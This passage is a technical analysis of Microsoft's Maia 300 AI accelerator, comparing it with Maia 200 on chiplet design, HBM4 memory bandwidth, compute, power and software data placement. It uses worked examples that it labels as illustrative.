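Maia 300 therefore seems to put each of Maia 200's clusters on its own compute chiplet. This is a guess based on the matching numbers, and Microsoft may have rearranged the tiles or changed how many there are.

### The largest die a machine can print

Microsoft gave broad reasons for the split. ServerNews paraphrases them as better efficiency, scalability and economics, and Peddie writes that the separate dies are tuned for bandwidth, connectivity and cost. Chip designers generally have four more specific reasons to divide a chip: the limit on die size, defects, room for memory stacks and the price of new manufacturing processes. All four fit Maia 300, but the launch coverage does not show how much weight Microsoft gave each.

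The size limit comes from lithography. The machine uses light to project the pattern of a mask, called a reticle, onto a silicon wafer one rectangle at a time, and each rectangle can be at most 26 by 33 mm. At 820 mm², Maia 200 fills about 96% of that area, so a single-die successor could have gained little except through denser circuits. TSMC has advertised its first 2-nanometre process as about 15% denser than an earlier 3-nanometre one for a typical mix of circuits.

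The limit applies to each die separately, so a package with several dies can contain more silicon than a single exposure could print. Nvidia also gets around the limit this way. The Blackwell Ultra processor in its GB300 racks has two dies with 208 billion transistors between them, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. The Express Tribune is therefore out of date when it contrasts Maia 300 with Nvidia's accelerators by describing them as having one massive computing chip. Nvidia joined two large dies of the same kind, whereas Microsoft divided its chip by function and used more than one manufacturing process.

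Microsoft had to split Maia 300's logic into separate dies only if those dies have a total area above 858 mm², the size limit for a single die.

### Defects and the cost of large dies

Every wafer comes out of the factory with some defects, scattered more or less at random. A larger die is more likely to contain one. If any defect ruins a die, the share of good dies, called the yield, is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

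TSMC's defect density figures for N2P are not public, so this example assumes 0.1 defects per square centimetre. At that density, an 820 mm² die has 0.82 defects on average, and 44% of such dies have none. A 200 mm² die has 0.2 defects on average, and 82% have none. The factory therefore has to process about 1,860 mm² of silicon for each working large die, compared with about 980 mm² for a set of four working small ones.

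The saving depends on testing the small dies before assembly. If the factory joined four untested dies, all four would be good only 45% of the time, which is no better than the yield of one large die. Testing lets the factory throw away a single bad 200 mm² die instead of the whole assembly.

Real chips tolerate some defects, which shrinks the advantage. Microsoft gave Maia 200 redundant tiles and SRAM to improve yield, according to StorageReview, so a fault in one of those parts doesn't necessarily ruin the die. The table also includes a case where spare parts can cover for any defect in 70% of the die, and another with a higher defect density. All the inputs are made up, and the figures ignore silicon wasted at the edge of the wafer.

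| Illustrative assumptions | Good dies at 820 mm² | Good dies at 200 mm² | Silicon per working chip: one large die | Silicon per working chip: four small dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 defects per cm², no spare parts | 44% | 82% | 1,860 mm² | 980 mm² |
| 0.2 defects per cm², no spare parts | 19% | 67% | 4,230 mm² | 1,190 mm² |
| 0.1 defects per cm², spares cover 70% of the area | 78% | 94% | 1,050 mm² | 850 mm² |

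Four small dies save only about a fifth of the silicon when the design has good spares, compared with almost half when it has none. Small dies help most when a process is new, because defect densities usually fall as a factory gains experience. N2P is new, so yield probably mattered more for Maia 300 than it would for a chip on an older process.

### Room along the edge for memory

HBM stacks have to sit next to the die that controls them, because their many connections work at high speed and low power only over a few millimetres. The length of the die's edge therefore limits how many stacks fit beside it. A stack is roughly 11 mm wide, so three fit along a 33 mm side. Two such sides hold six stacks, the number on Maia 200, and leave the shorter sides free for network and host connections.

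Eight stacks arranged the same way would sit four to a side, which requires about 44 mm per side. No single die can have a side that long. Designers can put some stacks along the shorter sides, but those stacks take up space that the network ports also need.

Chiplets can make room for more memory stacks because the group can be larger than a single die's limit of 26 by 33 mm, or longer and narrower. Two dies with 26 mm sides placed end to end have a combined side of 52 mm, enough for four stacks. Splitting a die without changing the overall size or shape adds no outer edge. Four square dies of 200 mm² have twice as much edge in total as one square die of 800 mm², but half of it faces inwards when they are pushed together in a square. These inward-facing edges can carry the links between dies.

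This reason is the most directly related to bandwidth, but it explains only part of the increase. Six HBM4 stacks running at Maia 300's speed would deliver 13.5 TB/s, compared with Maia 200's 7 TB/s. A single large die with six stacks could therefore have achieved more than half of the improvement, if its designers had found room for HBM4's wider connections, which have 2,048 data lines per stack. Maia 300's two extra stacks supply the remaining 4.5 TB/s.

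### What belongs on N2P

N2P is an improved version of TSMC's first 2-nanometre process. In this generation TSMC changed the transistor so that the gate, the part that switches it on and off, surrounds the channel through which current flows. This gives the gate better control of the current, so less leaks when the transistor is off and each operation takes less energy. Arithmetic circuits benefit most because their transistors are densely packed and switch constantly.

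Other parts of a chip benefit much less. The circuits that drive signals over Ethernet, PCIe or HBM connections must be a certain size to produce enough current, and the spacing of the contacts under the die also limits how small they can be. They take up almost as much area on a new process as on an old one, and each square millimetre costs more. Moving them to a 3-nanometre die saves N2P wafers for the arithmetic. It may also have saved design work, since TSMC made Maia 200 on a 3-nanometre process and Microsoft already had Ethernet ports and memory controllers for that process.

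SRAM has also stopped shrinking as fast as logic. Its cells stayed about the same size from TSMC's 5-nanometre process to its main 3-nanometre one, and are only modestly smaller at 2 nanometres. On cost alone, SRAM belongs on a cheaper die. AMD did this with some of the SRAM in the MI350, which has 256 megabytes of cache on its input/output dies, according to Wccftech.

Microsoft nevertheless kept at least some SRAM on the N2P compute chiplets, where it saves the most time and energy because it is close to the arithmetic units. The area it takes up may also be tolerable. TSMC has reported a density of about 38 megabits per square millimetre for SRAM on its 2-nanometre process. At that density, Maia 200's 272 megabytes would take up a total of about 60 mm² across four dies, before counting spare cells and wiring.

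### The price of crossing between dies

Sending a bit to another die takes more energy than sending it the same distance within one, because the signal has to pass through extra circuits and contacts at each end. Half a picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) per bit is a reasonable assumption for a short link in an advanced package. If the memory controllers sit on separate dies, all 18 TB/s of HBM traffic crosses at least one link, which would take about 72 W. ServerNews gives Maia 300's thermal design power as 950 W, so the links would use about 8% of it. A single-die design would save less than 72 W, because long wires across a large die also use energy.

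Crossing a link also adds delay, typically some nanoseconds. This matters less for language models than for many other programs. Hoefler points out that most AI workloads access memory in a pattern that software can work out in advance, so the chip can request data before it is needed. A mixture of experts is a partial exception, because the experts needed are not known until the router has chosen them.

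Each additional part makes assembly harder. By Deutscher's count, a Maia 300 package has 15 parts (seven logic dies and eight HBM stacks), compared with seven on Maia 200. If each part had a 99.5% chance of attaching properly, 97% of Maia 200 packages would work and 93% of Maia 300 packages. These percentages are also illustrative. Such failures are expensive because one bad joint can waste all the good dies and memory in the package. The factory can test the dies before assembly but can't fully test the links between them until afterward.

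The drawback that most affects bandwidth is that memory is no longer equally close to all the compute. Peddie reports that Maia 300 moved from uniform to non-uniform memory organisation across chiplets. On Maia 200, the on-chip network gives all four clusters access to all of HBM. On Maia 300, according to Deutscher, a compute chiplet reaches an adjacent HBM stack faster than one at the other end of the package.

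Programmers of Maia 200 already had to account for how far data travels, though on a smaller scale, because its SRAM is split among the clusters. Hoefler distinguishes transfers within a cluster from transfers to a remote one. In Maia 300, the distinction between local and remote memory also applies to HBM, which holds nearly all the data.

Suppose each of the four compute chiplets has two HBM stacks nearby. If software spreads a model's data evenly over all eight stacks, each chiplet reads three-quarters of its data from stacks nearer to another chiplet. At the full memory bandwidth of 18 TB/s, that is 13.5 TB/s of traffic between different parts of the package. If the links cannot carry that much, the chip falls short of 18 TB/s unless software places data near the chiplet that uses it.

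Designers do not always make the links between dies as fast as the memory. In AMD's MI350, a 5.5 TB/s connection joins the two input/output dies, while the HBM supplies 8 TB/s. If data is spread evenly over the two halves, half the reads cross between them, and this 4 TB/s of traffic fits within the link. With four memory regions instead of two, three-quarters of the reads would cross, so Maia 300 would need faster links relative to its memory to handle evenly spread data equally well.

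### Missing physical details

The launch coverage does not give the bandwidth of the links between Maia 300's dies, which is the most important missing figure for judging the chip. The 18 TB/s on the specification sheet is the total that the eight memory stacks can supply. Without the link bandwidth, it is unclear how much of that total a single compute chiplet can draw, or how much it loses when the data are far away.

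The coverage does not give the dies' areas. With them, readers could tell whether Maia 300 has more logic silicon than one exposure could print, and how much of that silicon uses N2P. Outsiders could also combine the areas with wafer prices and yields to estimate what the chip costs to make.

The packaging method is also unknown. A larger version of Maia 200's silicon interposer could hold all the parts side by side. TSMC also offers packages that connect neighbouring dies with small silicon bridges, and others that stack dies on top of each other. Stacked dies can have more and shorter connections, but heat from the lower die has to escape through the upper one.

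Maia 300's SRAM capacity is also unknown. ServerNews reports that software can manage the SRAM directly and keep model data and KV cache there. How much this reduces the load on HBM depends on whether Maia 300 has more SRAM than Maia 200's 272 megabytes, and whether a compute chiplet can use its neighbours' SRAM without routing data a long way across the package.

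## How much bandwidth was gained and how much compute was given up

Maia 300 has 2.57 times the memory bandwidth of Maia 200 and 1.36 times its peak compute. Microsoft increased compute much less than bandwidth but did not cut it, although some coverage of the launch suggests that it did.

### Where the extra bandwidth comes from

Three numbers determine the peak bandwidth of a chip's HBM: how many stacks it has, how many data connections each stack has, and how many bits per second each connection carries.

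memory bandwidth = stacks × connections per stack × speed per connection ÷ 8

The division by 8 converts bits to bytes. JEDEC, the industry body that sets standards for memory chips, specifies 1,024 data connections for an HBM3 stack and 2,048 for an HBM4 stack. HBM3E is a faster version of HBM3 with the same number of connections. Microsoft gives the total bandwidth and the number of stacks for both chips, so the speed per connection can be calculated from the formula.

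| | Maia 200 (HBM3E) | Maia 300 (HBM4) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Data connections per stack | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2.00 |
| Speed per connection (gigabits per second) | 9.1 | 8.8 | 0.96 |
| Memory bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 18 TB/s | 2.57 |

The whole bandwidth gain comes from adding data connections to memory. Maia 200 has 6,144 and Maia 300 has 16,384, each slightly slower than before. Most of the increase comes from HBM4, which doubles the number of connections per memory stack for any company that buys it. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* also credits HBM4 with a massive improvement in the memory of AMD's new accelerator.

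Memory makers widened the interface because very fast signals are hard to send. At higher speeds, each bit lasts for less time, so the receiving circuit has to be more precise and noise is more likely to corrupt the data. Doubling the number of connections avoids this problem, but the package has to fit twice as many wires into the same few millimetres beside each stack. Maia 300's connections still run faster than the 8 gigabits per second that JEDEC's HBM4 standard of April 2025 covers, so Microsoft must be using parts that memory makers rate above the standard.

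Maia 200's memory bandwidth is almost certainly 7 terabytes per second, although Hoefler gives the figure once in terabytes and once in tebibytes, which are about 10% larger. At 7 tebibytes per second, each connection would have to run at 10 gigabits per second, faster than the HBM3E that memory makers advertised, and Maia 300 would have only 2.34 times the bandwidth of Maia 200. With terabytes, it has 2.57 times the bandwidth, which agrees with the 2.5 that Microsoft advertises. The paper's total of 43 "PiB/s" for a system of 6,144 chips also fits 7 terabytes per second per chip better.

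Capacity rose by only a third, because a wider interface adds no memory cells. Each stack holds 36 GB on both chips, so the increase comes entirely from the two extra stacks. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of up to 64 GB, with more memory dies and more data in each die. Microsoft did not use these larger stacks, which are harder to make.

This changes the first limit an operator meets from bandwidth to memory capacity. In the earlier example of 100,000-token conversations, bandwidth limited Maia 200 to six at a time. Maia 300 has enough bandwidth for 19 within the same 20 milliseconds per token, but only 15 fit in its memory. For this service, more bandwidth would make each answer faster but wouldn't let the chip serve more users. Serving more users would require more memory capacity or a smaller cache.

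### Resolving the compute figure

*Microsoft's Maia 300 swaps raw compute for a 2.5x memory bandwidth gain* (Amir, 2026) gives the impression that the Maia 300 can do less arithmetic than the Maia 200. Peddie writes that compute rises by up to 36%, but the figure appears in a sentence about the bandwidth of a whole rack, just after he notes that a Maia 300 rack holds twice as many accelerators as a Maia 200 rack.

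The sentence therefore has two possible meanings. If compute rises by 36% per rack, each accelerator has only 68% of Maia 200's compute, or about 6.9 petaflop/s in FP4, and Amir's headline would be literally true. If compute rises by 36% per accelerator, each one has about 13.8 petaflop/s.

Peddie's percentage describes one accelerator, according to figures in a ServerNews report that includes an image of Microsoft's specifications. The report lists more than 13.8 petaflop/s in FP4 and 6.9 in FP8 for each Maia 300, compared with 10.1 and 5.1 for Maia 200, an increase of about 36% in both formats. A full rack has about 2.7 times the compute of its predecessor.

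Maia 300's actual peak in FP8 is 6.9 petaflop/s. The mistaken reading gives the same figure for FP4, because the chip does half as many operations in FP8 as in FP4 and the new rack holds twice as many chips. A reader who sees "6.9 petaflop/s" without a number format could easily take it as proof of a cut in compute.

A cut in compute would also have been odd given the hardware, because Maia 300's compute chiplets use a newer process than Maia 200's and the accelerator has a higher power limit. To cut compute, Microsoft would have had to leave out a large share of the arithmetic units that the new process made room for.

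The launch coverage gives no BF16 figure. On Maia 200, BF16 runs at one-eighth of the FP4 rate. If Maia 300 keeps that ratio, it reaches about 1.7 petaflop/s in BF16, but this is a guess because Microsoft may have changed the ratio.

### The new machine balance

Maia 300 can do about half as much arithmetic as Maia 200 in the time it takes to fetch a byte from memory. In FP4, dividing its 13,800 teraflop/s by its 18 TB/s of bandwidth gives a machine balance of about 767 operations per byte, compared with 1,449 for Maia 200. In FP8, the balance falls from 725 to 383.

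The crossover batch, the number of conversations at which a model becomes compute-bound, falls by the same proportion. With FP4 weights and short conversations, it falls from about 362 on Maia 200 to about 192 on Maia 300 for a dense model. For a mixture of experts with Qwen3's proportions, in which each expert receives one token in 16, it would fall from about 5,800 to about 3,070.

During decode, reading the 35 GB of weights in the made-up model with 70 billion FP4 weights takes 5 milliseconds on Maia 200 and 1.94 milliseconds on Maia 300. The arithmetic for each conversation takes 13.8 microseconds on Maia 200 and 10.1 microseconds on Maia 300. The table leaves out the KV cache and assumes that both chips run at their peak rates. "Arithmetic in use" is the share of peak compute that the batch needs.

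| Conversations in the batch | Maia 200: step time | Maia 200: arithmetic in use | Maia 300: step time | Maia 300: arithmetic in use | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.00 ms | 4% | 1.94 ms | 8% | 2.57 |
| 64 | 5.00 ms | 18% | 1.94 ms | 33% | 2.57 |
| 192 | 5.00 ms | 53% | 1.95 ms | 100% | 2.57 |
| 256 | 5.00 ms | 71% | 2.60 ms | 100% | 1.93 |
| 512 | 7.07 ms | 100% | 5.19 ms | 100% | 1.36 |

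At batch sizes up to about 192 conversations, Maia 300 is faster than the older chip by the full increase in bandwidth. Above 362, where both chips are compute-bound, it is faster only by the increase in compute. Between those sizes, the speed-up falls steadily as the batch grows. Maia 300 is faster at every batch size, which would not be true if Microsoft had cut its compute by a third.

The actual crossover is probably lower than 192, as in the estimates by Siavashi and colleagues for an Nvidia GPU. If Maia 300 also pads small batches with zeros, its arithmetic units will be busy well before they do 13.8 petaflop/s of useful work. But the crossover rises if software reaches a smaller fraction of peak bandwidth than of peak compute.

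### Why higher utilisation is not a gain in itself

At a batch of 64, Maia 300 uses a third of its peak compute, compared with less than a fifth for Maia 200. This higher utilisation reflects the lower ratio of compute to bandwidth and is not a separate advantage from the shorter step. At the same batch size and 18 TB/s, a chip with only 6.9 petaflop/s would use two-thirds of its peak compute but produce tokens no faster, while one with 26 petaflop/s, the figure if compute had kept pace with bandwidth, would use less than a fifth and produce them no slower.

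Higher utilisation means the operator is paying for less idle hardware. Arithmetic units take up silicon on TSMC's newest process whether a workload needs them or not. Idle units draw less power than busy ones, but they still leak some current, and the designers still have to provide enough power and cooling to run them all at once.

Speculative decoding uses some of Maia 200's idle arithmetic capacity. If each of 64 conversations has four tokens to process in a step, the weights require as much arithmetic as they would for a batch of 256. This adds no time on Maia 200, because 256 is below its crossover. On Maia 300, the step grows by about a third, from 1.94 to 2.60 milliseconds. Maia 300 is still faster, but speculation speeds it up less, so its advantage over Maia 200 shrinks from 2.57 times to 1.93.

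Long conversations change the comparison in Maia 300's favour. On Maia 200, the model is memory-bound at every batch size once conversations exceed about 600 tokens. On Maia 300, reading a thousand tokens of cache takes about 9 microseconds instead of 23, and the threshold rises to about 1,100 tokens, which is still only a couple of pages. For the long documents and agent sessions that Microsoft has in mind, this model would be memory-bound on both chips however many users share them, and the full 2.57-fold bandwidth gain would apply if the software can use it.

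Hoefler identifies the same problem with decode in Microsoft's own workloads. Microsoft's engineers wrote this about Maia 200, so while Maia 300 was in development, they knew where the earlier chip's arithmetic units sat idle.

### Compared with earlier Maia chips and with AMD

Maia 300 has 3.7 petaflop/s more FP4 compute than Maia 200, so Microsoft gave up compute only relative to what the chip would have had if compute had grown as much as bandwidth. By that measure, it gave up 12.3 petaflop/s.

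Bandwidth had already grown faster than compute in the previous generation. From Maia 100 to Maia 200, memory bandwidth rose 3.9 times and BF16 compute only 1.6 times, so the ratio of BF16 compute to bandwidth fell from 444 operations per byte to 181. Microsoft's highest published compute figure rose about 3.4 times, from 3 petaflop/s in a 6-bit format to 10.1 in FP4, partly because of the narrower format. Maia 300's highest figure is also in FP4, so the 36% change from Maia 200 is not due to a different format.

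Microsoft's emphasis also changed. When it launched Maia 200, it said the chip's FP4 performance per dollar was among the highest in any cloud, though its launch post added that feeding the chip with data mattered as much as operations per second. With Maia 300, Microsoft did much more to improve the supply of data than to raise FP4 performance per dollar.

AMD plans to pair similar memory with much more compute. CRN's *AMD Packs 432 GB Of HBM4 Into Instinct MI400 GPUs* reported that AMD's planned 2026 accelerators would have 40 petaflop/s in FP4 and 19.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth. That is 2.9 times Maia 300's compute with only 9% more bandwidth, for a machine balance of about 2,040 operations per byte. A dense FP4 model with short conversations would need a batch of about 510 to keep such a chip's arithmetic units busy.

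AMD sells its accelerators to customers who train models as well as run them, and training needs far more arithmetic per byte than decode. Microsoft designed Maia 300 for inference in its own data centres and can send other work to other hardware. AMD also shifted towards bandwidth, but less than Microsoft did. According to CRN, AMD's new series has twice the FP4 compute of its previous flagship, while bandwidth rises by a factor of 2.45, from 8 TB/s to 19.6 TB/s. AMD's ratio of compute to bandwidth therefore falls by about 18%, compared with 47% for Maia.

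The two designs also reach their bandwidth differently. If AMD's stacks hold 36 GB each, as Microsoft's do, AMD needs 12 of them to reach 432 GB, and each connection needs to carry only 6.4 gigabits per second. Microsoft gets nearly as much bandwidth from eight stacks by running them more than a third faster. This saves space in the package and probably money, but provides a third less capacity than AMD's design.

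### Why a chip cannot have more of both

A designer who adds a stack of HBM may have to give up arithmetic units because both draw on the same limited power, silicon, package space and budget. The physics of memory doesn't itself require this tradeoff.

Power is probably the tightest of these limits, because moving each bit between HBM and the processor takes energy, and Maia 300's 18 TB/s is 144 trillion bits per second. As an illustration, if each bit takes 4 picojoules with HBM3E and 3 with HBM4, which runs at lower voltages, memory traffic at full bandwidth would take about 224 W on Maia 200 and 432 W on Maia 300. ServerNews gives Maia 300's TDP as 950 W, 200 W more than Maia 200's. If the TDP includes the memory, the faster memory would use up that entire increase.

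On these assumptions, the rest of the chip has slightly less power than before, about 518 W compared with 526 W, but has to do 36% more arithmetic. Each operation would therefore need about 28% less energy. TSMC has advertised its first 2-nanometre process as using 25 to 30% less power than a 3-nanometre one at the same speed, so the new process alone could provide nearly all of the saving. Microsoft may have added 36% more compute because that was as much as N2P allowed with the power left after the memory. The company has not said how it chose the figure, and different assumptions about energy per bit would change how the power is divided.

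The same assumptions give a rough estimate of the power needed to add the compute that Microsoft left out. If all of the 518 W scaled with the arithmetic, another 12.3 petaflop/s would need about 460 W and bring the accelerator to roughly 1.4 kW. This is an upper estimate, because the 518 W also covers the network ports and other parts that would not grow. A rack draws about 1.7 kW per accelerator, so a megawatt supplies about 575 accelerators. If each drew another 460 W, a megawatt would supply about 450, and the data centre would lose about a fifth of its total memory bandwidth in exchange for arithmetic that decode rarely uses.

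A designer can leave part of this decision until after manufacture. Maia 200 has separate clocks for its arithmetic units, on-chip network and HBM, and Hoefler explains that Microsoft can use them to set up some chips for prefill and others for decode. Slowing the arithmetic on a chip that only does decode leaves more power for memory. The launch coverage does not mention separate clocks in Maia 300, but Microsoft is unlikely to have removed them. Clocks can shift power between parts of a chip but cannot add HBM connections, so the designers still had to settle the peak bandwidth before manufacture.

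Memory bandwidth and compute also compete for silicon area. The circuits that drive an HBM4 stack's 2,048 connections need space beside the memory, where a designer might otherwise put arithmetic or network ports. The shortage of this edge space, which chip designers call shoreline, is a main subject of the HBM4 analysis in *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025), which also discusses moving memory controllers off the processor. Maia 300 eases the competition for space by using separate dies, so the compute chiplets no longer have to contain the memory controllers.

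Memory and compute still have to share limited package space. Each HBM stack covers roughly a square centimetre, and the package has to hold eight of them along with the logic dies and the wiring between them. For compute to grow as much as bandwidth did, Maia 300 would have needed about 1.9 times as many arithmetic units at the same clock speed. That would have required larger or more numerous compute chiplets, and so a larger package, which costs more and is harder to assemble.

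Cost also limits both bandwidth and compute, because HBM4 and N2P wafers are among the most expensive parts of an accelerator and demand for both is high. Microsoft can spend a given budget on a few chips with plenty of compute or on more chips with less. For work limited by memory bandwidth, more chips produce more tokens, since each one adds 18 TB/s of bandwidth. That would be the wrong choice for a service that spends most of its time on prefill.

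### Bandwidth per watt

Microsoft claims that Maia 300 delivers about twice as much HBM bandwidth per watt as Maia 200, and the published figures support this. Maia 200 provides 7 TB/s within 750 W, or 9.3 GB/s per watt. Maia 300 provides 18 TB/s within 950 W, or 18.9 GB/s per watt, which is 2.03 times as much.

Schilling gives Maia 300's power as 1 kW, which is probably 950 W rounded up. At exactly 1 kW, the improvement would be 1.93 times, so the claim holds either way. If heise's estimate of 880 W for Maia 200 were correct, the improvement would be larger, at about 2.4 times.

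Compute per watt hardly changed between Maia 200 and Maia 300. In FP4 it rose 7%, from 13.5 to 14.5 teraflop/s per watt, or only 2% if Maia 300 draws a full kilowatt. The chip's power limit rose by 27% and its compute by 36%, so most of the extra compute comes with extra power. An operator who replaces Maia 200 with Maia 300 without changing total chip power gets about twice the bandwidth and nearly the same peak compute.

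These ratios compare a theoretical peak with a cooling limit. A chip in decode may reach neither, and its power draw depends on how much of its arithmetic hardware is idle. The ratios also leave out the host processors, switches and other equipment in the rack, which add about 0.8 kW to each accelerator's 950 W. Part of that overhead doesn't depend on the chip's bandwidth, so it adds less energy per token when the chip produces tokens faster.

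## Placing and shrinking data so that the bandwidth is used

Maia 300 reaches its peak memory bandwidth of 18 TB/s only while all eight memory stacks send data continuously, and software controls what they send and when.

Data take time to arrive from HBM, so the chip has to request them well before it needs them. To use its full bandwidth, it must keep an amount of data in transit equal to the bandwidth times the delay. With an illustrative delay of one microsecond, that would be 7 megabytes for Maia 200 and 18 megabytes for Maia 300. Software wastes bandwidth if it requests too little data at a time or waits for one calculation to finish before requesting data for the next.

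Microsoft calls its method of avoiding these pauses software-defined dataflow. Deutscher says Maia 300 also has a dataflow design, but the detailed public account is Hoefler's paper on Maia 200.

### Programs that run ahead of the data

In an ordinary processor, one stream of instructions both moves data and calculates with them. Maia 200 separates the two jobs. Small control processors run programs, written in C or C++, that only queue instructions for other units. Those units are direct memory access (DMA) engines, which copy blocks of data from one memory to another, and the matrix-multiplication units (tensor units) and vector processors in each tile. According to ServeTheHome, each unit has its own hardware queue and works through it independently.

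Maia 200 uses hardware counters called semaphores to stop a tensor unit from multiplying a block before it has arrived. An instruction can wait for up to two semaphores to reach a set value before it starts, and can change up to two when it finishes. A completed copy can therefore start a multiplication, which can start another copy when it finishes, without a control program intervening.

Control programs can run ahead because the addresses the chip reads depend on the sizes of the matrices, not the numbers in them. In a mixture of experts, they have to wait for the router to choose experts. Maia 200 keeps this wait short by passing the choice from a vector processor to the control processor in the same tile, which then starts transfers it has already prepared.

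### One multiplication from memory and back

A multiplication of FP4 weights by activations, the numbers that a model passes from layer to layer, goes through these steps on Maia 200:

1. A cluster's DMA engine copies a piece of the weight matrix from HBM to the SRAM that the cluster's tiles share. If several clusters need the same piece, the chip reads it from HBM once and sends each cluster a copy.
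2. A tile's DMA engine copies a smaller block into the tile's own SRAM and converts its number format on the way if necessary.
3. Once semaphores show that a block of weights and the matching block of activations have both arrived, the tensor unit multiplies them. Each block contains 32 by 64 numbers, and the unit gets through one pair of blocks per clock cycle.
4. The unit adds the result to a running total in 16 or 32 bits. A semaphore marks the input space as free, and the DMA engine refills it while the unit multiplies the next pair.
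5. After the last pair, the vector processor applies any remaining operations. DMA engines then copy the result to the cluster's SRAM, or to HBM if no nearby unit needs it soon.

Each tile has about 3 megabytes of SRAM for its tensor unit. This holds enough data for more than 700 cycles of work, or about 350 nanoseconds at 2 GHz, so a shorter delay in delivering data need not interrupt the arithmetic. In decode, though, the arithmetic units are idle most of the time, and the software's main task is to keep HBM busy.

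### Software-managed SRAM instead of caches

Most processors keep recently used data in a cache, where hardware decides what to keep. On Maia 200, software decides this for both levels of SRAM, according to Dighe and Levin. Deutscher calls Maia 300's SRAM a cache, but probably loosely, since ServerNews reports that software can manage it directly.

Caches work poorly for decode. The chip reads each weight once per token and doesn't need it again until the next token, by which time gigabytes of other weights have passed through. An ordinary cache would keep discarding useful data to make room for these weights. Software can instead let the weights pass through and keep other data in place. Dighe and Levin give the example of attention, where the tile's SRAM can hold queries, partial scores and as many keys and values as fit.

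This cuts HBM traffic for intermediate results but hardly reduces weight reads, because all the SRAM combined could not hold even one layer of the made-up model.

Caches also need extra circuits to record what they contain. Hoefler cites research that found an overhead of 30 to 35% in area and energy, and 10 to 15% more time per access. When researchers converted a set of scientific programs by hand from caches to software-managed memory, the programs ran 13% faster on average. Maia could gain more speed than this, because many of those programs access memory less predictably than a language model does. Still, the saving in silicon and energy is the better-supported reason for choosing software-managed memory.

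### Measured use of compute and bandwidth on Maia 200

Hoefler reports tests of 6,143 matrix multiplications in sizes relevant to AI inference. The Maia 200 in the test had nine active tiles per cluster and ran at 2 GHz. For each size, the program repeatedly read both matrices from HBM, multiplied them and wrote the result back until more than a millisecond had passed. The table gives the best result in each category, so most sizes did worse.

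| Format | Best share of peak compute | Best share of peak bandwidth when memory was the limit | Bandwidth reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.69% | 51.4% | 3.6 TB/s |
| FP8 | 96% | 56% | 3.9 TB/s |

The compute results show that the semaphores and queues can keep the arithmetic units almost fully busy. The bandwidth results matter more for decode but are much weaker. Hoefler attributes this to the small size of the matrices, since larger ones in the test soon did enough arithmetic per byte to become compute-bound. BF16 multiplications used more than half the bandwidth only when their matrices took up over 119 megabytes in total. Reading 119 megabytes takes 17 microseconds at the full 7 TB/s, so at half the bandwidth it took about 34.

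A fixed delay at the start or end of every multiplication would make small matrices use bandwidth poorly. A delay of 17 microseconds would account for the result, but that is surprisingly long for a chip that can start on the first small block it receives. Imperfect overlap between reading and arithmetic can explain only part of the loss. In FP8, the test's least arithmetic-heavy multiplications did 95 operations per byte, well below the chip's balance of 674, so they could have reached 88% of peak bandwidth even with no overlap.

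Maia 300's speed advantage over Maia 200 depends on what causes the loss. If the loss is a constant share of peak bandwidth, Maia 300 would reach about 9 to 10 TB/s and keep its full 2.57-fold advantage. If the loss comes from a fixed delay of 17 microseconds, the 119-megabyte multiplication would take about 24 microseconds on Maia 300 instead of 34 on Maia 200, which is only 1.4 times as fast.

Real decode could do better than either estimate, because the order of the weights is known in advance and software can request them early. The test also leaves out batches smaller than roughly 85 conversations in BF16 and 50 in FP8, which correspond to its lowest arithmetic intensities. The paper doesn't test attention separately, although attention accounts for most of the memory reads in long conversations. Its Qwen example doesn't help, because the reported speed is too high for one chip serving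 one conversation.

Until Microsoft publishes measurements from Maia 300, any estimate based on 18 TB/s is worth repeating with about half that figure. In the example with 100,000-token conversations and 20 milliseconds per token, Maia 300 would serve 10 conversations at 56% of its peak bandwidth, down from 15 at full bandwidth, while Maia 200 would drop from six to two. Maia 300's relative advantage would grow because both chips must read the weights at every step, which leaves the slower one little time to read the caches.

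### Keeping data near the compute that needs it

Each of Maia 300's compute chiplets reaches some HBM stacks faster than others, so software should also choose which stack holds each block of data. Peddie writes that software can place data near the compute that uses it.

An illustrative example shows how much the choice could matter. Each of the four compute chiplets has two adjacent stacks that supply 4.5 TB/s. Links between each chiplet's group and the rest of the package carry a hypothetical 2 TB/s in each direction. Each chiplet does a quarter of every multiplication in the made-up model, so it has to read 8.75 GB of the 35 GB of weights for each step.

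| Where the weights are | What sets the pace | Time to read all weights | Effective bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chiplet's share is in its own two stacks | The HBM | 1.9 ms | 18 TB/s |
| Each chiplet's share is spread over all eight stacks | The links, which bring 6.6 GB to each chiplet | 3.3 ms | 10.7 TB/s |
| All weights are in the two stacks beside one chiplet | The links, which carry 26 GB away from that chiplet's group | 13.1 ms | 2.7 TB/s |

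Maia 200 needs 5 milliseconds at its peak, so the worst placement would make the new chip much slower than the old one. A program written for uniform memory could cause this by filling the stacks in order. Spreading the data evenly is a safer default. With links of about 3.4 TB/s or more, it would add some delay and use some extra energy but would not reduce bandwidth.

The weights of a dense model are fairly easy to place well, because they stay where they are and only the activations have to cross between chiplets. If each token has 8,192 one-byte activations, a batch of 64 tokens brings half a megabyte into a layer with about 440 megabytes of weights. Each chiplet can multiply the activations by its own part of the weight matrix and send the others its part of the result.

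KV caches are harder to place because they grow during a conversation and disappear afterwards. If software put the whole 16 GB cache of a 100,000-token conversation beside one chiplet, reading it would take 3.6 milliseconds. In many models, each token's key consists of several independent sets of numbers. With eight such sets, each chiplet could keep two and read its part in 0.9 milliseconds. Splitting caches this way also keeps the chiplets equally busy when some conversations are much longer than others.

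In a mixture of experts, the router's choice of experts determines which stacks the chip has to read. In a model like Qwen3, if each chiplet keeps 32 of a layer's 128 experts, a batch of 16 tokens needs about 20 experts per chiplet on average. By chance, the busiest chiplet will typically need about 23, and the others have to wait for it. Software can avoid this by splitting every expert across all four chiplets, but that produces smaller matrices, which might use the bandwidth less efficiently.

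### Storing numbers in fewer bits

Another way to get more from the bandwidth is to store each number in fewer bits. Maia 200 can use a narrow format for storage and a wider one for arithmetic. The tile's DMA engine converts the data at the full speed of the transfer, so they stay narrow all the way from HBM to the tile. This also saves SRAM space and reduces traffic on the on-chip network. For Maia 300, Peddie reports an enhanced version of MXFP4 and new storage formats of less than 3 bits, also with conversion in hardware.

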